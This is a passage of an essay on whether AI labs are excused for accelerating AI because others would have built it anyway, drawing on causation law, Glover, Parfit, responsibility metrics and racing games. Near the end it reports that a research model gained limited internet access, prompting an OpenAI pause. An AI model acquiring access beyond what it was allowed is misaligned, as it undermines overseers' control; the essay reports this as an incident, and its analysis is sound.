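Even if another company would have built the same models at about the same time, the defense still depends on premise 3, that people are not to blame for an outcome they did not change. Courts and philosophers have considered this idea in cases involving merging fires, firing squads and weapons laboratories, and few of them accept it in this simple form.

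### Two fires, one house

Suppose two campers carelessly start separate fires. The fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, the first camper did not cause the loss, because the second fire would have burned the house anyway. The same is true of the second camper, so under this test neither camper caused the loss.

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test avoids this result. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that the legal scholar Richard Wright set it out in 1985. The test counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome. For the house, one such set might be the first camper's fire, wooden walls and dry weather. The walls and the weather would not have been enough without the fire, so the first fire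 is a cause. The second fire is a cause too, because it is necessary to a similar set.

Wright and Puppe's *Causation* (2016) treats the but-for test as a special case that works only when nothing overdetermines the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States always hold both people liable when each of two culpable acts was enough to cause the harm. They usually don't hold people liable when several each failed to prevent a harm and any one failure was enough. That might help someone accused of not slowing AI down, but the charge here is that people founded and funded the labs.

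### Backups that never acted

On the defense's account, AI is closer to preemption than to the two fires, because the accused acted and the others were only backups. A set of conditions that were together sufficient for the boom that followed ChatGPT might include cheap chips, the transformer, investors with money and OpenAI's decision to release it. The other conditions were not enough at the time without that decision, so the decision counts as a cause under the NESS test. Google's chatbot can't replace it in the set, because Google hadn't released the chatbot.

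Courts treat backups the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the person whose act took effect is liable for the harm and the person whose act came too late is not. For example, a poisoner does not cause a death if someone shoots the victim before the poison works. The legal scholar Jason Neyers, who uses this example in *Loss of a Chance et al* (2004), points out that one has to decide which cause took effect before applying the NESS test. That decision is easy for chatbots with public release dates but much harder for the spread of an idea, such as the belief that AGI was possible.

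In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, as Loutensock explains in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Jones decides to kill Smith and does so. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black would have forced him to do it if he had changed his mind. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but he seems fully responsible, because Black was only a backup who never had to do anything, and Jones would have acted the same way without him. The founders of the AI labs have less of an excuse than Jones, since nobody would have forced them to start a company.

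Wright and Puppe describe an exception that might help the defense, a "no worse off" limit on legal responsibility. It applies when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through some condition for which nobody was responsible. Cheaper graphics chips don't meet this test, because chips do not train models unless somebody pays for it, and the people who would have paid are responsible for their own choices. "Almost certainly" is also a high standard. The evidence on timing may meet it for the claim that large language models would have come eventually, but not for the claim that they would have come by about 2024.

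A person can cause something without doing wrong, and Wright and Puppe argue that lawyers have confused causation with wrongdoing for decades. Founding an AI company was legal, and many people think it was good. The but-for test can't settle the disagreement over whether it was wrong, because it only tests for causation.

### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that a harm would have happened anyway in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so if the excuse is good, it is hard to think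 of any wrong it would not excuse.

He still takes it seriously, because he thinks an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that this view has an awkward implication. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, nobody acts wrongly when many people together produce a terrible result that none of them could have changed alone.

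Glover answers in part that people often mistake a small difference for none. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's whole plate, and so has plainly robbed someone of lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, if a thousand people together brought AGI forward by a year, each person's share would be nearly nine hours.

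Acts also have side effects. The scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do something useful, makes such research more respectable among his colleagues, and can no longer criticize it without looking like a hypocrite. The most important side effects are what Glover calls spirals, in which one person's act encourages others to do the same, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it. The race to AGI looks like a spiral, since Google's purchase of DeepMind frightened Musk into funding OpenAI, and OpenAI's chatbot then frightened Google. A lab can't use its rivals' eagerness as an excuse if its own example made them more eager.

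But Glover thinks the excuse sometimes works. If the side effects are too small to matter, he would accept it rather than adopt what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. He thinks that principle puts too much weight on keeping one's hands clean. He adds that when the excuse works, it may be better not to say so in print, and he hides this conclusion at the end of his essay. A defender of the labs can therefore use Glover's argument, but only by showing that equally capable people would have done the same work and that the labs did not set off a spiral.

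Fairness may matter as well. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, suggests that he dismisses fairness too quickly, because not doing one's part can be unfair even if nobody else has to work harder. Someone who asks others to be careful with AI while joining the race could face this complaint even if joining changed nothing.

### Parfit's moral mathematics

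In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. One is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that single act matter. In his example, X and Y shoot someone at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but both act wrongly because together they kill the victim.

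Parfit limits the group to the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Otherwise the group could include Fred Astaire, who did nothing wrong, because the victim would also have survived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

The rule works less well for a backup who never acts. If Y stood by with a loaded gun and never fired, it is not obvious that X and Y did anything together. Parfit's strict sense of "harm" even supports the defense. He says that a rescuer who saves a man's life does not, for moral purposes, benefit him if somebody else would certainly have saved him. It seems to follow that a lab does no harm by speeding up AI if another company would certainly have done the same.

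But Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already building larger and larger models before GPT-3 came out. If these rivals and the accused labs together brought AGI closer, then on Parfit's view they may all share the blame. Pointing to Google as a substitute therefore does not clear the accused labs.

### Replaceable workers and founders

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) applies similar reasoning to career advice. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but the person who would otherwise get the job would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one additional life a week. Harm can be counted the same way. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she probably causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than her replacement would have, and she can give much of her salary to good causes.

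MacAskill's claim is narrower than premise 3. He is comparing careers for someone who wants to do good, not deciding who is to blame for what has already happened. He also refuses to apply the claim to hit men or concentration camp guards. In his main examples, the worker does no more harm than the replacement would, or causes harm only as a side effect of a much greater good. One example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

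The founders of the AI labs mostly did the opposite. They recruited the best researchers they could find and tried to build better models than anyone else, although Anthropic held back its first chatbot for a time. MacAskill's argument also assumes that many people want the job. That was true of an ordinary engineering job at Google in 2023, but hardly anyone was waiting to invest in DeepMind in 2010.

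MacAskill discusses jobs that would violate a person's moral commitments, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is offered work at a chemical weapons factory and knows that a more eager scientist will take the job if he refuses. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but contrasts him with Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated so that he could support Karl Marx. People who joined AI labs to make them safer can compare themselves to Engels. The comparison is less convincing if their work made the lab's models more powerful, since Engels did not advance capitalism much by working in the family business.

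Replacing someone is also more complicated than in Sophie's case. In *Which ethical careers make a difference*, Todd (2012) points out that hiring a replacement starts a chain, because the replacement leaves another job, which somebody else then fills. If Sutskever had turned OpenAI down, for instance, OpenAI might have hired someone from another lab, and Google would have kept Sutskever. The full effect depends on what everyone in the chain would have done.

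80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded, later became more cautious about replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it told readers they would need a much more detailed analysis before they could be confident that replaceability made someone's impact low, and that people well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. This makes it hard to claim that the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were exceptionally talented but easy to replace.

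### Degrees of responsibility

Responsibility does not have to be all or nothing. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5, so any one of the candidate's remaining supporters could have changed the result. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the real vote had been 6 to 5, k would be 0, and each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1.

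As a rough illustration, suppose the outcome is that a model as good as GPT-3 exists by 2022. If Google was the only other company that would have built one, one change is needed before the outcome depends on OpenAI, so OpenAI's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If Microsoft and Meta would also have built one, it is 1/4, and with five other such companies it is 1/6. On this measure, a strong case that other companies would have built the model reduces OpenAI's responsibility but never brings it to zero.

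The result also depends on which alternatives one considers reasonable. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if one has to imagine Billy not throwing, but 1 if one may suppose that his rock misses. Halpern's later version of the theory, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), keeps this feature. In the case of ChatGPT, Billy missing corresponds to Google continuing to refuse to release its chatbot. This is easy to imagine because Google had already refused several times, and it would put OpenAI's degree of responsibility for the early boom at 1.

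Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally. They say that President Truman was clearly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly requires looking at what else he could have done.

### Effects that add up to more than the total

The eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6, almost twice the responsibility for one election. Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. Suppose two people found a company that neither could have founded alone. If either had stayed out, the company would not exist, so each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, and the two effects add up to two companies.

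Dividing a group's total effect among its members can lead to bad decisions, as one of Parfit's examples shows. Four people are needed to save a hundred trapped miners, but one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If each rescuer counts only a quarter of the miners, joining the rescue is worth 25 lives, and leaving seems better. But leaving would save fifty people and let a hundred die. Each rescuer should count all hundred miners when deciding what to do, even though the four figures add up to 400.

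Individual counterfactual effects can also add up to less than the total harm. In the case of the two fires, each camper's counterfactual effect is zero, so the sum is zero even though the house burned down.

Both errors are possible in arguments about AI. If DeepMind needed both Hassabis and Thiel, each may have brought AGI forward by as much as DeepMind did, and a critic who adds their effects together counts the same months twice. A defender makes the opposite error by arguing that the whole safety community was replaceable because each member was.

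### Hastening a harm

Showing that AGI would have come eventually does not excuse anyone who made it come sooner, if its earlier arrival does harm. Every murder only hastens a death that was already certain, and no court would accept that as an excuse.

How much sooner a harm happens still matters. Parfit describes a man who has drunk poison and would die painfully within minutes, but somebody else kills him painlessly first. The killer shortens his life slightly but spares him the pain, and Parfit concludes that the killing was not worse for him. Parfit still thinks the killer acts wrongly, as one of two people who together caused the death. A similar difference seems to exist in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who merely hasten a harm that was about to happen may have more room to argue that they chose the lesser evil.

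Estimates of how much the labs brought AGI forward run from months to many years, and even a few months could matter a great deal. If AGI were certain to kill all eight billion people, getting it six months earlier would take away about four billion years of life, whereas if it cured the main causes of death, a six-month delay would mean more deaths. So even if AGI was bound to come, whether the labs are to blame for speeding it up depends partly on whether it will be good or bad, which people disagree about.

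Researchers might also discover in those six months how to prevent the catastrophe, in which case it was not certain. Critics of the labs are mostly concerned about losing that chance. Premise 3 doesn't cover this loss, because people who remove a chance of avoiding a harm make the harm more likely.

### What people could have foreseen

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. In an example that Chockler (2016) repeats in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the degree of responsibility that agents should expect to have, given what they know before they act:

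blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

Suppose a founder in 2015 thought there was an even chance that five other companies would soon build the same thing and an even chance that none would. The founder's degree of blame would be ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1, or about 0.58. If there turned out to be five others, the founder's responsibility would be 1/6, but the degree of blame would still be 0.58.

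The defense that someone else would have done the same work is weaker when it relies on hindsight. Hassabis expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years, so he could hardly have thought in 2010 that a rival was about to do the same work. OpenAI's founders have a better argument, because they feared that Google would build AGI first.

People can also be to blame for harm they should have foreseen. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero when judged by what the doctor knew. But if the medical literature documented the danger well, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known and checked. By that standard, the degree of blame would be high.

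The speed of AI progress was hard to foresee. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts over 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Professional-standard forecasters and the public expected far too little progress, and AI experts also expected too little. If experts couldn't predict 18 months of progress in the mid-2020s, it seems harsh to blame an investor for failing in 2010 to predict the next decade.

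But Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so they expected more progress than almost anyone else. Many of the accused had also warned about the danger before they founded or funded a lab. Tallinn even described his investment in Anthropic as proliferation. The accused may not have known how fast AI would improve, but they can't claim they were unaware of the risk.

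### Credit needs the same test

If others would have built AI anyway, others might also have made it safer. If Christiano was right that others would have developed RLHF, the safety community deserves little blame for any commercial boom it caused, but also little credit for making chatbots better behaved. By the same reasoning, Parfit's rescuer deserves little credit for saving a man whom somebody else would have saved.

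A defender can still claim a lot of credit and accept little blame, but has to show that others were less likely to have done the safety work than the capabilities work. This is plausible for some safety work. Companies earn money from more capable models, so many of them would have tried to build one. They also have a commercial reason to stop chatbots from insulting customers. But they had much less reason to study how a future AI system might escape human control, and few people outside the community were doing so in 2015.

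The same test applies to critics. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant suggested that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of efforts to recruit and train people to work on catastrophic risk, those efforts had probably done much more harm than good. Someone replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits the same way, including the influence the community now had over people's decisions because it had spent years warning about AI. This person thought that influence might outweigh the harm from the three labs' acceleration, but still found it plausible that the efforts had done much more harm than good so far. Another participant doubted that slower progress would have given people much useful time, and thought that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

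The demand for consistency is fair, but the reply is a different defense from overdetermination, because anyone who says that the benefits outweighed the acceleration accepts that there was some. The reply also assumes that nobody else would have started a movement against catastrophic AI risk. Stories about machines turning on their makers are much older than the safety community, so the argument that ideas about thinking machines were already "in the groundwater" applies to fears about them too. Someone would probably have raised the alarm eventually, though perhaps only after the models had become powerful. Critics who call only the warnings replaceable and defenders who call only the labs replaceable therefore both need to explain the difference.

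## Does the argument justify building frontier AI now?

People sometimes use the claim that AI was coming anyway to excuse their past work, and sometimes to justify what they plan to do next. The claim excuses past work best if that work changed nothing, but it justifies future work only if that work will change something, because a lab with no effect on when AI arrives, how safe it is or who controls it could not claim to be building it for the public good. Anyone who uses the claim for both purposes has to explain why a lab would have little effect on how soon AI arrives but a large effect on how safe it is.

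OpenAI's managers can also still decide whether to start the next training run, though nobody can undo the company's founding.

### From Altman's email to Anthropic's bet

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman used the argument as a reason to build AI. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees.

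Altman treated the arrival of AI as inevitable but who would build it first as undecided. This position is consistent, and it accepts only the "eventually" version of premise 1. But his plan added a second well-funded team, which gives the first a reason to hurry. Google's response to ChatGPT seven years later was an example.

Anthropic's founders gave a different reason in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They thought that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. They concluded that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models, at an organisation that made safety a priority. They acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", because such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems.

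In January 2026 Anthropic openly linked its strategy to the inevitability of powerful AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, describes the strategy as a "calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Holden Karnofsky, a named contributor to the document, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 for a similar reason.

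Building frontier AI now can raise the risk of catastrophe even if AGI is inevitable. Suppose each extra year of safety research before AGI would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A lab that brings AGI forward by two years must then lower the chance by two points in some other way to make up for the lost research time. Showing that AGI is inevitable doesn't show that a lab can do this.

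### The Mechanize argument

The founders of Mechanize, who made the argument about GPT-4's computing needs discussed earlier, go further than Altman or Anthropic. Barnett and colleagues write that "the only real choice" is between speeding up the automation of work and leaving someone else to begin it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which people can invent things.
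2. Independent inventors and isolated civilisations often arrive at the same technologies, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
3. People can hold back a technology if something else works almost as well, but not if it gives whoever adopts it a quick and overwhelming advantage.
4. AI that replaces workers gives such an advantage, so any country that refuses it will fall far behind.
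5. Full automation will therefore come, and efforts to stop it can only delay it.
6. Full automation will do much more good than harm, so people should hasten it.

For step 2, besides multiple discovery, they point out that when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs also had irrigation, currency, city grids and a professional army. For step 4, they compare a vacuum cleaner, which needs a person in every room, with a thousand robots that could clean a thousand rooms on their own. They conclude that AI tools that only assist people will eventually lose to AI that replaces people.

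The first five steps are predictions, and only step 6 gives anyone a reason to act. If full automation would be a disaster, the same five steps would be a reason to delay it as long as possible, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible. They spend most of the essay on inevitability and only a few paragraphs on benefits such as medical cures and material abundance. When critics challenged the essay online, Barnett said he wanted to accelerate AI because it could save billions of lives, which is a serious argument but doesn't depend on inevitability.

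### Nuclear weapons, cloning and other tests of restraint

Technologies that people have apparently chosen not to use pose a problem for step 3. Barnett and colleagues accept that heavy regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they attribute this to the fact that Americans could still burn coal, oil and gas. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

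Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, because governments failed to prevent them but have been fairly successful at limiting their spread and use. Only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. The world's stockpile is far smaller than at its Cold War peak, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. AI may be harder to limit, because anyone who steals a trained model can copy it cheaply. But the data centres that train the largest models are expensive and hard to hide.

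Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. The first point is reasonable, since a cloned scientist would need 20 years or more to grow up, and AI can give an advantage much sooner. But a generation is a long time in this debate. If governments held back AGI for 25 years, safety researchers would gain more than twice as much time as has passed since OpenAI was founded.

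In an older case, China delayed the westward spread of silk production for several centuries without any general restraint, by keeping the method secret from foreigners who had strong incentives to learn it. Silk production did eventually spread, so the case fits step 5, but a delay can last long enough to matter to everyone alive when it begins.

### Can people choose the order?

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, is the best-developed reply to the essay. Drago takes the title from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He uses it for the belief that technology is predestined and that nobody is therefore to blame for speeding it up.

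Drago points out that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys but never used it for transport. One could answer that Mexico has plenty of wheels today, but he replies that a theory is impossible to disprove if its defenders can always ask for more time. Such a theory is also of little use to a lab deciding what to do this year, because it is compatible with a wait of centuries.

Drago argues, more practically, that people can choose which of two technologies to develop first, even if both will eventually exist. This is called differential technological development. For example, people can build tools for cyberdefence before tools for cyberattacks. He also points to renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors paid to develop wind and solar power before these were competitive, and now they are. This is a good objection to step 3, which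 treats the existence of a substitute as fixed, when people can sometimes create one.

Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers can substitute for AI that replaces them. He expects people to pay a lot to stay employable, but he worries that once too many have lost their jobs, they will no longer have the money to sustain that market. Renewable energy also took decades to become competitive, and AI developers may not leave that much time for these tools to do the same.

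Anthropic appeals to the same principle, since one of its stated goals in 2023 was to "differentially accelerate" safety work. Drago's argument judges a frontier lab by whether its work advances safety more than it advances everything else, so it doesn't count against every lab.

Drago is less convincing about AI's own history. He says choices such as Google's publication of the transformer and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT have brought general intelligence decades closer. As evidence, he cites how quickly experts' forecasts have shortened, but they would have shortened no matter who caused the progress. He also finds it odd that Mechanize is recruiting engineers for something it calls inevitable, but the two are consistent, since Mechanize openly wants them to make it happen sooner. The recruiting does suggest that good engineers are scarce. If so, those who refuse to join may slow progress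 a little.

Other critics argue that history does not follow even a roughly fixed course, because a few people can redirect it at certain moments. One cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Inventions are different because another lab can still pursue an idea that one lab decides against, whereas a war that somebody prevents may never happen.

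A determinist can still reject the Mechanize founders' conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares AI to the end of the British Empire. Independence was bound to come, but Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer doesn't want the United States to stop AI development alone, and worries about people who will die if medical progress is slow. But the writer argues that people who speed up AI leave society less time to prepare, and should defend that choice instead of posing as "innocent agents of gravity".

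### Competition and the appearance of fate

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more ambitious objection. He grants that humanity is not very good at acting together, but argues that it could improve, and that a civilisation able to plan could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. In his view, some people are building tools for coordination while others are trying to make human labour worthless, and the outcome depends on who succeeds first. He adds that people who have staked their careers on automation will find it hard to see that there is a choice, which may be true but is not evidence that they are wrong.

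In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both sides in the dispute over technological determinism can be right, under different conditions. When countries or companies compete hard, those that reject a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. The survivors end up with much the same technology, whatever they wanted, which is why technology sometimes seems inevitable. When competition is weak, people's values and institutions have more influence.

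Japan illustrates both conditions well. After a long period of civil war, it had more than two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most foreigners out, and it did little to improve its guns. In 1853 American warships arrived, and Japan soon had to modernize. Its rulers could neglect a military technology for generations, but only while nobody strong enough to punish them was nearby.

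If Dafoe is right, AI looks inevitable largely because labs and governments are competing. Barnett and colleagues treat the pressure to compete almost as a law of physics, but people can change it through treaties, regulation or trust. This is very hard, as Kulveit's critics would point out, and President Trump's refusal in 2026 to work with China on AI safety made it harder.

### Inevitability and readings of history

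Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements about history and philosophy. They write that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to accept that machines can be intelligent, that history follows much the same pattern over long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Calling AGI inevitable requires certainty about all three.

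People can go badly wrong when they extend a curve. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off in an S-shaped curve, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

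Some of the sceptical evidence that Fisher and Severini discuss now looks weaker. They mention warnings that AI might soon run into limits on training data or start to learn mainly from its own output, but AI has since improved faster than almost all forecasters expected. This doesn't undermine their own warning that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. They trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the rewards of building superintelligent machines would drive people to compete to be first.

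### Two labs, two games

A simple game shows how a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Two labs each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards AGI or wait until they know how to make it safe. The table gives one lab's payoffs in two versions of the game, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs wait | 4 | 4 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
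| This lab races alone | 3 | 5 |
| This lab waits alone | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, both labs would most like to wait together, but neither wants to wait alone. If the other lab waits with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is better only if 4p > 2 + p, so p must exceed two thirds.

Suppose each lab thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will wait. Waiting has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both wait and get 4. Then a widely read essay convinces them that AGI is inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 60%. Waiting now has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the essay was right, although only their expectations of each other had changed.

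Trust is harder to maintain with more labs. If a lab has four rivals that decide independently, and one of them racing is enough to spoil the benefits of waiting, then a two-thirds chance that all four wait requires each to be more than 90% likely to wait (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

In the second game, a lab that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner can dominate the market. Racing is now the better choice whatever the other lab does. It yields 5 rather than 4 if the other lab waits, and 2 rather than 0 if the other lab races. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will wait does better by racing. The labs need an outside authority to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing, for example, would cut the 5 to 3 and the 2 to 0, so waiting would never be the worse choice.

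Which game real labs are playing depends on what they want and what they believe about the danger. Vinge's prediction resembles the second game. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer AI progress to be slow enough to make the transition more manageable, which fits the first game better. The Mechanize founders fit neither game, because they want full automation soon even if nobody else is racing. A lab that says it has no choice but to race is in effect claiming either that it is in the second game or that it is in the first and doesn't trust its rivals. In the latter case, the lab has a reason to look for ways to build trust as well as a reason to build AI.

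### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause AI development, alone if necessary. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

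Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could be less safe. This is the outcome of waiting alone, which has a payoff of 0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

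The decision is good evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to commit to stopping alone, but weaker evidence that a lab can't stop alone, because a company that earns money from its models has an interest in believing that it can't. The decision also gave other labs a reason to expect less restraint from Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

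OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work that year, but only briefly. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

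The pauses show that a leading lab can stop its most important work when it finds a fault in its own safeguards, but not that it could stop for long without losing its lead. Rivals have usually taken months to match a leading model, so a lab loses little in 11 days. OpenAI could also fix the fault without anyone else's cooperation. A pause until researchers know how to control superhuman AI might last for years.

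On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision, and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

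The statement shows that many informed people don't accept the calculated bet as sufficient justification. It may also make racing more damaging to Anthropic, whose reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers. But it put pressure on only one lab, which could end up slowing down alone. The signers also disagreed about whether AI should advance faster or slower, so their signatures aren't evidence that they support a joint pause.

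None of these events tested whether the labs could stop together. If the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind mean what they say about regulation, at least two leading labs might accept a pause that also bound their competitors. They would still need a way to check that the others had stopped, and American labs would probably want Chinese labs included. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the measures safety advocates had mostly supported so far, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough". A lab that says it races because it can't trust its rivals could show it means it by saying publicly which verified agreement would make it stop.
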